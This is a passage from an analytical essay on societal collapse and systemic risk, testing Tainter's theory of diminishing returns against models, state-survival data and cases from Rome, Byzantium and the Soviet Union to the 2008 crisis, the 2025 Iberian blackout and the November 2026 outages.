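On the invented curve used earlier to illustrate Tainter's theory, the surplus shrinks gradually once complexity passes its best level, but Tainter defines collapse as taking no more than a few decades. A big enough shock could bring the society down quickly, but then the speed would come from the shock. Falling returns can produce a sudden collapse by themselves only if each loss makes the next one more likely.

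### How one loss can lead to the next

Suppose ten villages share the cost of a canal and its guards equally, and any village may leave. One village values the service at 10 sacks of grain a year, the next at 11, and so on up to 19. While the service costs 100 sacks a year, each village pays 10 and they all stay, but then the cost rises to 110.

| Villages still paying | Share of each (sacks) | Villages that now leave |
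|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | the one that values the service at 10 |
| 9 | 12.2 | those at 11 and 12 |
| 7 | 15.7 | those at 13, 14 and 15 |
| 4 | 27.5 | those at 16, 17, 18 and 19 |

A 10% rise in cost destroys an arrangement that was stable the year before. Something like this may have happened at Chaco Canyon.

The example also counts against Tainter's description of collapse as economising. Together the villages valued the service at 145 sacks and it cost 110, so the breakup made them worse off as a group, even though each departure made sense to the village that left. They could have avoided it by charging more to the villages that valued the service most, by forbidding anyone to leave, or by simplifying the service until it cost 100 sacks again.

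Ecologists describe such a point of no return as a loss of resilience. A diagram in *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), an article on the news site Phys.org, applies the idea to ageing societies. In the diagram, a young society recovers from a moderate disturbance, but in an old one the same disturbance starts a self-sustaining change that turns it into something else. Falling returns could bring a society to that point, but so could anything else that slowly weakened it.

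### A simulation of Tainter's theory

Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, turned Tainter's argument into a computer model. Their society has 400 members, each standing for something like a family line, with random links between them. All of them start as labourers who produce energy. The model then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a resource level R between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. A low R stands for a problem such as a drought.
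2. The society produces E = R(N_L + N_C^φ). Here N_C is the number of coordinated labourers, those with a link to at least one administrator, and N_L is the number of other labourers. The exponent φ is slightly above 1, so coordinated labourers produce more.
3. If output per head falls short of a fixed requirement, the coordinated labourer with the most links becomes an administrator and stops producing. (The first administrator is simply the labourer with the most links.)

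In the main example, φ is 1.05 and the requirement is 1 unit per head. The first few administrators add more output than they would have produced as labourers, because each is linked to many labourers whom nobody has coordinated yet. Once every labourer is linked to an administrator, appointing another only removes a producer. The next table shows the formula's results, starting in the first row with no administrators and nobody coordinated.

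| Administrators | Output per head when R = 1 | Chance of a shortfall at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20 | 1.28 | 3% |
| 40 | 1.21 | 6% |
| 60 | 1.14 | 14% |
| 80 | 1.07 | 38% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 200 | 0.65 | 100% |
| 300 | 0.31 | 100% |

With 100 administrators, the society produces about as much per head as it did with none. By then even the best possible year produces too little, so the society appoints another administrator at every step. After 300 more steps, nobody is left to produce anything.

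The most useful result is that the process accelerates. With 20 administrators, a shortfall comes about once in 40 steps. Each response to a shortfall makes another more likely, until shortfalls come at every step. A long period of apparent stability could therefore end quickly compared with how long it lasted. Once the decline is under way, it is steady, and each further hundred administrators reduces output per head by about a third of a unit. A step has no fixed length in years, so the model cannot be used to distinguish a collapse over thirty years from a decline over three hundred.

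The collapse also results largely from the model's assumptions. In the basic version, the society never removes an administrator, and it keeps appointing more even after the last appointment reduced output. If it stopped at 20 administrators, its output would average about 1.2 units per head for as long as the simulation ran.

Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2024) published a revised version with a more conventional formula, in which each extra labourer adds less than the last. They concede that, without a way back from administration to labour, collapse is "hardwired into the system". They defend this assumption by pointing out that Tainter rarely found societies voluntarily reducing their complexity. They also restate his theory as a conditional claim that collapse will eventually come if energy is limited, problems sometimes require more complexity, complexity has costs and nobody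 can reduce it. The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends on whether people can in fact reduce complexity.

Schunck and colleagues compare their result with an earlier model by other researchers, in which the number of warriors depended on the food available. In that model, collapse became less likely as societies grew more complex. Some such dependence seems realistic, since a government that runs out of grain cannot keep hiring.

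The 2021 paper also tests a version in which members change roles at random. Suppose all N members of the society have become administrators, and each has a probability p of returning to labour at each step. On average pN of them return, while a shortfall creates at most one new administrator. The society therefore recovers if p is greater than 1/N, which is 0.25% for 400 members. Below that rate, random changes can hasten the collapse because they turn everyone into administrators sooner.

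When Schunck and colleagues set the rate of random role changes at 2%, so that eight members changed roles at a typical step, the society settled with slightly more administrators than labourers and survived for thousands of steps. But it produced only about 0.5 units per head, half of what it supposedly needed. The model has no famine, so its members can live indefinitely on output that would not sustain real people. The society avoids collapse only in the sense that its output never reaches zero. Random reshuffling is also a poor model of a government that chooses which offices to close.

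### Whether states weaken with age

If growing complexity slowly drains a state's reserves, old states should be more likely to fall than young ones. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) tested this with survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age.

If a state's risk of ending were always 0.35% a year, about half of all states would last 200 years, and half of those would last another 200. A state that survived two centuries would be no more likely to fall in its third than in its first. An earlier study found this pattern among 42 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE.

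Scheffer and colleagues studied a much larger sample, 324 premodern states over five millennia according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. The pattern was similar in Europe, the early Americas and China, and according to Resilience it also appeared in Seshat, a historical database with 291 political units. A person's risk of death, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years.

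This supports the idea that something inside states wears them down. It is much weaker support for Tainter's theory, because most theories of collapse involve something that builds up over time. Scheffer and colleagues list four possible causes: environmental damage, growing complexity, growing inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population. A state that exhausted its soil over two centuries would produce the same curve as one whose administration kept growing. Hartley finds in *State Crisis Theory* that researchers in five separate traditions each claim to explain such crises. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to compare states of the same age that differed in, for example, the size of their administration.

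The levelling off is also ambiguous. Under Tainter's theory, we would expect the risk to keep rising if complexity kept accumulating. It may have levelled off because the states that lasted had found ways to reform, or because the weak ones had already fallen. Suppose half of all new states are sturdy, with a yearly risk of 0.2%, and the rest are weak, with a risk of 1%. The average risk starts at 0.6%. After 200 years, most of the weak states have fallen and the average among the survivors is about 0.33%, though no state has become safer. In real data, this sorting could hide the fact that every state was still weakening.

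The rise in the first two centuries may partly reflect how historians define states. Scheffer and colleagues used the database described in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), which includes only states whose institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. An empire that fell apart when its founder died might never have qualified, so young states may look safer than they were. *Unbalanced social–ecological acceleration led to state formation failure in early medieval Poland*, for example, describes a state that formed in the tenth century and soon collapsed because its elite failed to connect its political, economic and cultural networks.

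The database doesn't show how long each state took to end, because it records only an end date. Kemp notes that scholars use 1177 BCE as the date of the Bronze Age collapse even though it unfolded over decades. An "end" may also be a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, or Rome's change from republic to empire, after which the Roman state became more complex. Kemp also left out 30 cases, including the Maya, because their dates or status as states were too uncertain. The study therefore shows that old states were more likely to end, but not that they ended suddenly or lost complexity when they did.

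### How past crises ended

Researchers who work with Seshat have also compiled a database of 168 crises (periods of rising unrest or institutional failure) from prehistory to the industrial age. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (Jehn, 2024) summarises an early version of the results. About half of the crises involved a civil war, but only about 5% ended in some kind of collapse. The median crisis lasted 22 years, though some ended within a year and others lasted more than two centuries.

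The crises that did not end in collapse were often terrible. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026), who helped build the database, report that the vast majority of crises led to mass death, civil war, the failure of vital institutions or collapse. Tainter's theory is about only collapse, which occurred in about eight of the 168 cases (five per cent). That is far too few to show what distinguishes states that collapse from those that suffer but survive.

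*All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) found that the various outcomes of crises were uncorrelated and largely unpredictable. This is a problem for any theory in which one underlying process leads states to a characteristic end. Tainter could fairly reply that his theory explains why a state is vulnerable, and that what happens next depends on the particular shock and the state's neighbours. But he would then be giving up the claim that falling returns lead to collapse rather than to civil war or conquest.

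Crises late in a state's life were slightly more severe than earlier ones. Jehn regards this finding and the research on ageing as two failed attempts to disprove Tainter's theory. But both results would also fit the theories of Kemp and Turchin, and the trend in severity is weak, so neither was a demanding test of Tainter's theory.

Individual cases show more clearly how a state's condition affects the harm a shock does. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett et al., 2023) compares the two halves of China's Qing dynasty (1644–1911). In the eighteenth century, droughts and floods caused little unrest because the state distributed food from public granaries. Similar disasters in the nineteenth century hit a state with corrupt, neglected granaries, too little farmland for its population and thousands of frustrated candidates for office. One of these candidates, Hong Xiuquan, led the Taiping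 rebellion, among the deadliest civil wars in history.

This supports the view that vulnerability matters as much as the hazard. The cause of the decline is less clear. The granaries might have decayed because the state could no longer pay for them, as Tainter would expect, but corruption and rivalry over offices fit structural-demographic theory better. The dynasty also did not end suddenly. It outlasted the Taiping war, which ended in 1864, by nearly fifty years.

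The Ottoman Empire survived a worse crisis between the 1580s and 1630s, when drought, rebellion, famine and disease killed or displaced so many people that parts of the empire lost half their population or more. It remained a large and fairly effective state long afterwards. Hoyer and colleagues partly credit its irrigation works and its system for distributing food and other resources, the kind of institutions a government short of money might be tempted to cut.

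A few states avoided the worst by reforming. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines four: early republican Rome, England and Russia in the nineteenth century, and the United States in the Progressive Era, around 1900. In England, for example, the government passed laws on wages and safety after mass protests by working people. Such laws need inspectors and courts, so they made the state more complex, and the added complexity seems to have been worthwhile. These states had serious problems even though more complexity could still bring returns.

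Some evidence suggests that setbacks can also strengthen a population. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* finds that groups that had been through repeated declines coped better with later ones, perhaps because the survivors passed on what they had learned. If so, a series of small declines may be safer than a long period of growth followed by a large one.

### Rome's long decline

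The Western Roman Empire also took a long time to fall. Roman describes its negative returns as lasting some 400 years. Nearly three centuries passed between the death of Marcus Aurelius, who spent the empire's last great reserve, and the removal of the last emperor in Italy. The final breakdown, from the invasions of the early fifth century to 476, took about seventy years. Only this phase is close to rapid in Tainter's sense.

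In 2019 Sabin Roman and Erika Palmer published a mathematical model of the Western Roman Empire between 500 BCE and 500 CE. It links the size of the army, the amount of territory, and the production and debasement of coins. In the model, conquest brings in wealth to pay soldiers and more soldiers can conquer more land, but eventually the army's pay exceeds the metal available for coins.

Roman and Palmer found that part of this system was neutrally stable, which means that a disturbance neither fades nor grows. Similarly, a marble pushed across a flat table stops in a new place instead of rolling back or falling off. A neutrally stable system does not recover by itself, but it has no point past which it suddenly collapses, so a government has time to change course. Roman and Palmer concluded that the best way to prevent the decline would have been to stop debasing the coinage and reduce the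 army and territory under Marcus Aurelius.

Diocletian and Constantine later did almost the opposite. Marcus probably could not have followed the model's policy, since Germanic tribes were attacking the frontier and an emperor who withdrew might have lost his throne to a general who promised to fight. But if the model is roughly right, falling returns did not make Rome's collapse unavoidable at that stage.

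### Byzantium in the seventh century

Tainter's main example of deliberate simplification is the eastern half of the empire, which later did something similar to what Roman and Palmer recommend, though under far greater pressure.

A war with Persia from 602 to 628 exhausted the Byzantine Empire. Arab armies then took Syria and Egypt, its richest provinces, and within a generation the empire had lost perhaps half its territory and much of its revenue. Emperor Heraclius had already halved the pay of soldiers and officials in 616, and in Tainter's account, Constans II halved military pay again around 659. Soldiers could not live on what remained, so the government settled them on land in the provinces, where they farmed to support themselves. Their sons inherited both the land and the duty to serve.

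This removed several steps from running an army. Previously, officials had assessed and collected a farmer's tax, had coins minted and sent them to the frontier, where a soldier used them to buy food another farmer had grown. Now the soldier grew much of the food himself. The state needed fewer tax collectors and coins, and each region's commanding general took over much of its civil administration.

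The rest of society also became simpler. Many cities shrank to fortified hilltops, low-value coins almost disappeared from everyday trade in much of the empire, and fewer people went to school. But the state survived. It held Constantinople against an Arab siege in 717–718, slowly recovered territory, and by 1025 was the strongest power in the region. Tainter thinks the new army was more effective for its cost because the soldiers were defending their own farms.

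Historians disagree about how deliberate this simplification was. Warren Treadgold, like Tainter, dates the land grants to Constans II. John Haldon and others think the change was slower and less planned. In their view, unpaid troops found ways to live off the districts where they were stationed, and the government formalized this only later. If Haldon is right, the Byzantines simplified more from poverty than by choice. That would make their case a weaker model for policy, but the state still became cheaper to run without collapsing.

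It is harder to explain why this does not count as a collapse, since the empire lost a great deal of complexity within a few decades, as Tainter's definition requires. The main difference from the West is that a central government kept collecting taxes, commanding armies and appointing officials. The distinction between simplification and collapse therefore depends on whether the central government survives, though the two may look much the same to someone living in a shrinking provincial town.

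The case also complicates Tainter's argument that a state among rivals cannot safely simplify alone, because simplifying does not always make a state weaker in ways a rival would exploit. The Byzantines simplified despite having an extremely dangerous neighbour, reducing the cost of each soldier while keeping as much fighting strength as they could.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union is the most important modern case, because an industrial superpower ceased to exist within a few years. Its economy grew at more than 5% a year in the 1950s, but by the early 1980s growth had slowed to about 2% or less, even though the government kept investing heavily. The economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer concluded in 1995 that the Soviet economy had unusually severe diminishing returns on capital, because its industry was bad at replacing workers with machines. Central planners also had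 to set targets and prices for an ever wider range of goods.

This fits falling returns well, yet for two decades the result was stagnation. The country's rapid breakup was more like the example of the ten villages. After Mikhail Gorbachev loosened political control in the late 1980s, the fifteen republics could threaten to leave. Russia, the largest, declared its sovereignty in June 1990, and in 1991 it and other republics withheld revenue from the central government. Each withdrawal left the centre with less to offer those that remained. The union had dissolved by the end of December 1991.

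The Soviet collapse has other possible explanations. The oil price fell sharply in 1986, nationalism was strong in the Baltic and Caucasian republics, and Boris Yeltsin had personal reasons to abolish the Soviet presidency, which outranked his own office. Roman mentions the Soviet Union as an example of collapse through competition with the United States. Falling returns help to explain why the leadership attempted reform, but not why the reforms ended in dissolution. China's leaders also reformed a planned economy, but they kept political control and held the country together.

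The harm to people was severe. Russia's output fell by roughly 40% between 1990 and 1998, and the life expectancy of Russian men dropped by about six years between 1990 and 1994. Wars broke out in Chechnya, Tajikistan and the Caucasus. But power stations and railways kept running, schools stayed open, and there was no general famine. Households grew much of their own food, and by the late 1990s they produced about nine-tenths of Russia's potatoes. Russia's output returned to its 1990 level by about 2007.

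The end of the Soviet Union has some features of a collapse by Tainter's political definition. Fifteen smaller governments replaced one that had controlled a sixth of the world's land, and central control of the economy disappeared. But each new state set up its own currency, border guards and foreign ministry, so the number of institutions may have increased. The breakup shows that a modern state can fall apart very fast while industrial society survives. It does not show what would happen if the power stations and railways failed too, because most of the engineers who ran them stayed at work.

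### Whether complex societies can simplify

The writer Clay Shirky, whom the economist Arnold Kling quotes in EconLog (2010), makes the strongest version of the claim that complex societies cannot simplify gradually. Paraphrasing Tainter, Shirky writes that when societies fail to downsize in an orderly way, "it isn't because they don't want to, it's because they can't". He argues that their parts are so interlocked that nobody can make things slightly simpler, and that elites resist the few changes that are possible, so the society stays as complex as ever until it suddenly collapses.

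Shirky goes further than Tainter, who considers voluntary simplification extremely rare but not impossible. Byzantium is a counterexample to the claim that it is impossible. It is more plausible that simplification is unusual and difficult, and Shirky's two reasons should be considered separately.

Interlocking is a real obstacle to simplification when other activities depend on the part being removed. Abolishing the Soviet planners' targets took very little time, but factories had relied on the planners to find suppliers and customers, and much of the fall in output came from losing these connections before new ones had formed. To simplify safely, a government needs to build the replacement first, and it needs some surplus because it will have to pay for both systems for a while. A state that waits until its reserves are gone may have no way to simplify except collapse, as Shirky argues.

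Other institutions are easier to remove. In 1978 the United States decided to deregulate its airlines, and in 1985 it closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled their fares and routes. Flights continued, because a different agency was responsible for safety and the airlines could set prices themselves. But the airlines then developed fares that changed by the hour and loyalty schemes with their own rules, so the industry as a whole may have become more complex even though the government became simpler. Someone who counts only laws and agencies could mistake this transfer of complexity from government to airlines for simplification.

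Elites also commonly resist change, and the crisis database offers some evidence of this. In Jehn's summary, states with more complex administrations carried out fewer reforms after a crisis. Reform followed 65% of the crises that included a revolution but only 23% of the others, which suggests that entrenched groups often have to lose power before reform can happen. However, the researchers counted reforms that improved freedom or well-being, such as wider voting rights and public works, and many of these add institutions. The finding is evidence that complex administrations resist change, but it does not measure how often they become simpler.

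Invasion may have made the Byzantine changes easier by ruining many of the landowners and city councillors who would have opposed them. This suggests that simplification is most likely during a crisis that damages the old elite without destroying the central government.

The physical systems of an industrial country are the hardest to simplify. A Byzantine soldier could go back to farming because most people around him already farmed. The residents of a modern city depend on electricity to pump their water and keep their food cold, and there are too few wells and too little firewood for them to live without it. A country can often remove rules, offices and whole layers of government and still keep its power stations running, as the successors of the Soviet Union did. If it lost the power stations, no simpler system could support the same number of people.

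## Does a connected world absorb shocks or spread them?

If drought ruins one country's wheat, that country can avoid hunger by buying wheat elsewhere. But the extra buying raises the price of bread in countries that had plenty of rain, so trade both absorbs the shock and spreads it. Which effect matters more depends on how large the shock is and how many places it hits at once.

Suppose 25 countries have equally large harvests, each varying by about 10% from year to year. If the harvests vary independently and the countries share their grain, the combined harvest varies by only 10% ÷ √25, or 2%. But if each pair of harvests has a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because the same ocean currents affect the countries' weather, the combined harvest varies by about 5.3%. Adding more countries with the same correlation could never bring that below 5%. Trade therefore protects people much better against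 local bad luck than against a shock that many countries share.

### How banks share a loss

Economists used to disagree about whether banks are safer when they lend to many other banks. Some argued that each lender then bears a smaller part of any loss, while others argued that a failure has more ways to spread. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved that either side can be right, depending on the size of the loss.

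In their model, a bank must pay its depositors before it pays the banks that lent to it. If it cannot pay everyone in full, it defaults, and those lenders divide what is left. Their losses may then make them default too.

These figures are invented but follow the model's rules. Each of ten banks earns 52 and owes its depositors 50, so it has 2 to spare. Each bank also owes other banks a total of 90, and other banks owe it the same total. One bank then loses part of its income. The table shows how many banks default, including that one, under three patterns of lending.

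| Loss at one bank | Ring, in which each bank borrows from only one other | All ten banks lend to one another | Two separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

When all ten banks lend to one another, a loss of 15 at one bank leaves it 13 short on its debts to the other nine. Each of them loses about 1.4, which it can cover with its spare 2. A loss of 40 leaves the first bank 38 short, so each of the others loses at least 4.2 and defaults.

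The threshold is the total spare money in the network, here 10 × 2 = 20. A fully linked network is the safest arrangement for shocks below this threshold. Above it, the fully linked network and the ring are the least safe, and groups with only weak ties to each other do better.

Separating the groups saves five banks when the loss is 40, but it causes four more to fail when the loss is 15. It also shifts part of the larger loss from the banks to depositors. In the fully linked network, the ten banks' spare money covers 20 of the 40, and the stricken bank's depositors lose the other 20. With separate groups, only five banks contribute, so the depositors lose 30.

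The size of the debts matters as well as their number. If each bank owed the others only 9 in total, or 1 to each, a bank's failure would cost each of the others at most 1, which their spare 2 would cover. Even a loss of 40 would bring down only one bank. Acemoglu and colleagues show more generally that increasing all the debts between banks by the same proportion makes a network more fragile, whatever its pattern.

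Reserves matter here, as they do in Tainter's theory. If each bank had only 1 to spare, the threshold would fall from 20 to 10. A loss of 15 would then bring down all ten banks instead of one, because the same links would spread the shock rather than absorb it.

The result depends on default, which turns a small shortfall into an abrupt failure, so it does not apply to every kind of network. In earlier work on supply chains, Acemoglu and other colleagues assumed that a loss at one firm causes only a proportional loss at its customers. How much total output varied then depended heavily on whether a few industries supplied most of the others, and not on the density of links.

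### Food trade and export bans

Exports can fall by a much larger share than harvests. Suppose a country grows 100 units of grain, eats 80 and exports 20. If a drought destroys a tenth of the harvest and the country feeds itself first, its exports fall by half. If the drought destroys a fifth, the country exports nothing. The countries that import its grain bear the whole loss, even though their own harvests are normal.

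Michael Puma and colleagues (2015) simulated large losses of European wheat and Asian rice, using real trade networks from different years. The number of trade links in both crops doubled between 1992 and 2009, and the poorest countries became more dependent on imports. When the simulation cut Asian rice, these countries lost an average of 8.2% of their staple food supply with the trade network of the mid-1990s, and 14% with that of 2005–2009. The median loss was much smaller in both periods, so a few countries bore most of the loss.

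Trade and stored grain can still absorb a large shock for a while. Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues (2020) modelled a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan whose smoke cooled the planet for several years. Reserves and trade made up for most of the lost food in the first year. By the fifth, the amount of maize and wheat available had fallen by 13% worldwide, and by more than 20% in 71 countries with a combined population of 1.3 billion.

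*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025), by Florian Jehn and colleagues, considers a larger war between the same countries. It finds that most countries would lose between half and all of their imports of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, mainly because the cooling would hit the big exporters hardest. If a worldwide loss of infrastructure reduced harvests by the same total amount but more evenly, most countries would lose only a quarter to a half of their imports. Where the damage falls can matter as much as its size. The study includes only the effect of smaller harvests, so it probably understates the losses if governments also ban exports.

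The rice crisis of 2007–2008 shows how much damage export bans can do without any shortage. The world rice harvest was a record, but wheat and oil prices were rising, and India restricted rice exports to keep food cheap at home. Vietnam and others followed. The Philippines, a major importer, rushed to buy at almost any price. Thai rice rose from under $400 a tonne in January 2008 to around $1,000 that spring. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson later estimated that governments' attempts to shield their own markets caused about 45% of the rise in the world price of rice and nearly 30% of the rise for wheat.

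Each export ban lowers prices in the country that imposes it and raises them elsewhere, which gives other governments a reason to impose their own. The rice market is especially sensitive because countries export only about a tenth of what they grow, so withholding a small share of the harvest removes a large share of what importers can buy. The panic ended quickly, though. The price began to fall in May on news that Japan might release rice from its stockpiles, before any of that rice had reached the market.

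### The financial crisis of 2008

The financial crisis began with American home loans to people with poor credit. House prices started falling in 2006, and many of these borrowers stopped paying. Banks had bundled the loans into securities and sold them around the world, so investors could not easily tell who would bear the losses. On 15 September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt with more than $600 billion in assets.

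The next day, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, announced that it could no longer repay its investors in full. Such funds lend for short periods, and many people treated them like bank accounts. Lehman's debt made up little more than 1% of this fund, but investors feared that other funds had similar losses and withdrew roughly $300 billion within a week. The funds then stopped lending to companies that had nothing to do with housing, some of which needed the money to pay wages and suppliers.

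The crisis spread through fear and falling prices as well as through debts. When a bank that needed cash sold securities, the same securities lost value at other banks, even banks it had never dealt with. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the danger partly to how similar the banks' investments had become. Cutting the loans between banks would not have stopped this kind of contagion.

The financial crisis did far more damage than the mortgage losses that triggered it. Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist at the International Monetary Fund, compared an early estimate of losses on risky American mortgages, $250 billion, with the $4.7 trillion of world output that forecasters expected the crisis to destroy. World trade shrank by about 12% in 2009, and American unemployment reached 10%.

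Governments stopped the panic with money from outside the failing network. The US Treasury guaranteed money market funds, Congress authorised $700 billion for rescues, and the Federal Reserve lent dollars to foreign central banks. In the ten-bank example, a gift of 21 to the stricken bank would cut its loss from 40 to 19 and save the other nine. The worst of the panic passed within months, but American employment did not return to its earlier peak until 2014, and Greece's output is still below its 2007 level.

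### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 spread in seconds. That morning the grid had met the usual safety standard, which requires it to survive the loss of any single component. The first power plants in Spain disconnected at 12:32. According to Digital Substation, a website on electricity grids, more than 700 megawatts of solar power then disconnected in the Badajoz region, followed within two seconds by nearly 1,000 megawatts in five provinces. By 12:33:29 the whole peninsula had lost power.

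The cause was high voltage, not a shortage of electricity. Power plants disconnect to avoid damage when the voltage rises too far. But some of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and made more plants disconnect. The grid's automatic defences then cut off customers. This helps when there is too little power, but it can raise the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines.

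ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published an expert panel's final report on the blackout. The panel blamed several interacting causes, including oscillations in the grid, poor voltage control and differences in how plants regulated voltage. Some critics blamed Spain's reliance on renewable energy. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews that the government and some experts rejected this, and that the panel emphasised the failure to control high voltage. The panel also found that grid operators could fix the problems with existing technology.

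The lines to Morocco and France disconnected during the cascade. This left Spain and Portugal without outside help, but, like the gap between the two groups of banks, it also kept the failure from spreading further. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* describes only brief disturbances in a small area of south-west France.

Within 15 minutes of the collapse, operators began bringing in power from France over the same lines, and then from Morocco. Hydroelectric plants that could start without outside power also helped. Portugal's grid was fully restored shortly after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning. If the blackout had also covered France and Morocco, operators would have had to rely on plants that could restart on their own, and recovery would probably have taken longer.

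### The technology outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures disrupted email, air travel, banking and government networks in the United States, and some reached far beyond the country. In *Incidents in the news*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) collected what was known about nine of them.

| Date | System | Reported trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Hidden software defect under heavy load |
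| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | New router |
| 13 November | Workday, which runs payroll for many employers | Backup site that altered live databases |
| 13 November | Anthropic | None published |
| 16 November | United Airlines | None published |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Security patch |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |
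| 17 November | Marriott | Unspecified technical problem |

The Microsoft 365 outage affected 74 countries and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). In its incident report, Microsoft (2026) explained that three ordinary events had coincided: maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from another service had moved to the remaining ones, and American demand was at its daily peak. The servers could have handled all this if they had not had a bug. When some stopped responding, the system automatically redistributed their traffic, which normally protects users but here would have added to the load on other servers with the same bug.

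The FAA's failure led to the longest nationwide halt to departures since September 2001. A technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had tried and failed to install a router on 21 October. On 13 November he installed it despite continuing trouble caused by a flaw in a fibre-optic line. The installation set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line, the agency's head told Congress in testimony reported by MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights.

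About 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely, but airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. The network stabilised after L3Harris, the company that runs it, blocked traffic from El Dorado and a site in Texas (Scribner, 2026, *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*). Departures resumed after more than four hours, though airlines needed days to get crews and planes back into position. The FAA then switched off the function responsible on about 60 similar routers. L3Harris had carried out similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic, so those upgrades had not revealed this weakness.

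In several of these cases, a safeguard helped cause or spread the failure. Workday's backup site damaged the data it was supposed to protect, and the FAA's backup line carried the flood of messages. Adding a backup reduces risk only if a fault in it cannot harm the main system.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and most of the companies involved said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. But some may be linked indirectly. AI tools have found many security flaws, and organisations are hurrying to patch them before hackers can use them. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the NSA's network was disrupted for three days. The director of national intelligence attributed the disruption to patches for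 PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Bank executives reportedly told Congress that patching caused other outages too, but Hochstein found explicit reports of this only for the NSA.

Whether nine failures in six days are too many for coincidence depends on how common such failures are. If news outlets normally report five in six days and the failures are independent, about four six-day periods a year will have nine or more. If they normally report two, this should happen only about once in seventy years. Nobody has a reliable count, and after the first few outages, reporters were probably more likely to cover a small one such as Marriott's sign-in trouble. The cluster is therefore weak evidence that outages are becoming more common or more closely linked.

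### What recovery shows

Societies recovered from all three events. People repaired the systems, and none of the failures turned into a general breakdown of food, water or government. This is evidence of resilience, and it counts against the view that a modern economy is so tightly connected that any serious failure will bring it down.

But if a system has a threshold, its recovery from one shock is little evidence that it would survive a larger one. A loss of 21 would bring down all ten of the fully linked banks, while losses of 9, 15 and 19 would each cause a single default. Someone who had seen only the three smaller losses would naturally conclude that the network contains failures very well.

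Each recovery also depended on something outside the failed system. Governments rescued the banks, neighbouring countries helped to restart the Iberian grid, and the engineers who repaired the networks in November had electricity and working telephones. Simultaneous shocks could remove this help, the main concern behind the theory of synchronous failure. For example, engineers restarting a grid need to talk to one another, but many phone masts have batteries that last only a few hours.

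A successful rescue can also use up reserves. US federal debt held by the public was about 35% of national output in 2007 and is now about 100%, partly because of the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. The government can still borrow, but it has less room to than it did in 2007. Rome was in a similar position after Marcus Aurelius spent its treasury.

The absence of a global collapse so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of a collapse had been the same every year since 1945, eighty years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 3.7%. Today's network of internet services and global supply chains is only about thirty years old, and thirty years without a collapse would rule out only a yearly chance above about 9.5%. The true risk may be far lower, but we can't tell from this record.

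The record is also biased, because people can look back only on disasters that left survivors. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) call this bias the anthropic shadow. Anyone examining the past would find that humanity had survived, however high the risk of extinction had been. The bias is much weaker for collapse, since a global collapse would probably have left survivors who could write about it. The absence of a global collapse is therefore evidence against a very high risk of one, though the record is short.

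### Measuring the slack that remains

Measuring a network's spare capacity can show how close it is to its threshold, but counting failures cannot. In the fully linked network of banks, losses of 9 and 19 each cause one default, but the first leaves the banks with 11 of their original 20 in spare money and the second leaves them with only 1.

Regulators already make such measurements for banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested how the 19 largest American banks would cope with a deeper recession, and found that ten needed another $75 billion in total. Testing each bank alone can miss the effect of all of them selling at once. The Bank of England therefore asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and other firms how they would respond to the same market shock. It then told them how the others' responses had changed conditions, asked again, and published the results in 2024.

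Governments could do the same for electricity, telephones, payments and food by asking the companies involved to plan for the same week-long blackout. If three hospitals and a phone company all expect emergency diesel from one depot, each plan may look sound even though the depot can supply only one of the four. The Iberian grid passed a test in which components failed one at a time, so these exercises also need to include many components failing for the same reason.

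Companies would have to reveal their suppliers, at least to a regulator. Researchers could then measure every few years how many of a firm's direct suppliers share a supplier further up the chain, as in the research Manheim cites. A rising figure would support the view that the economy is becoming more fragile, especially if the shared suppliers had no substitutes.

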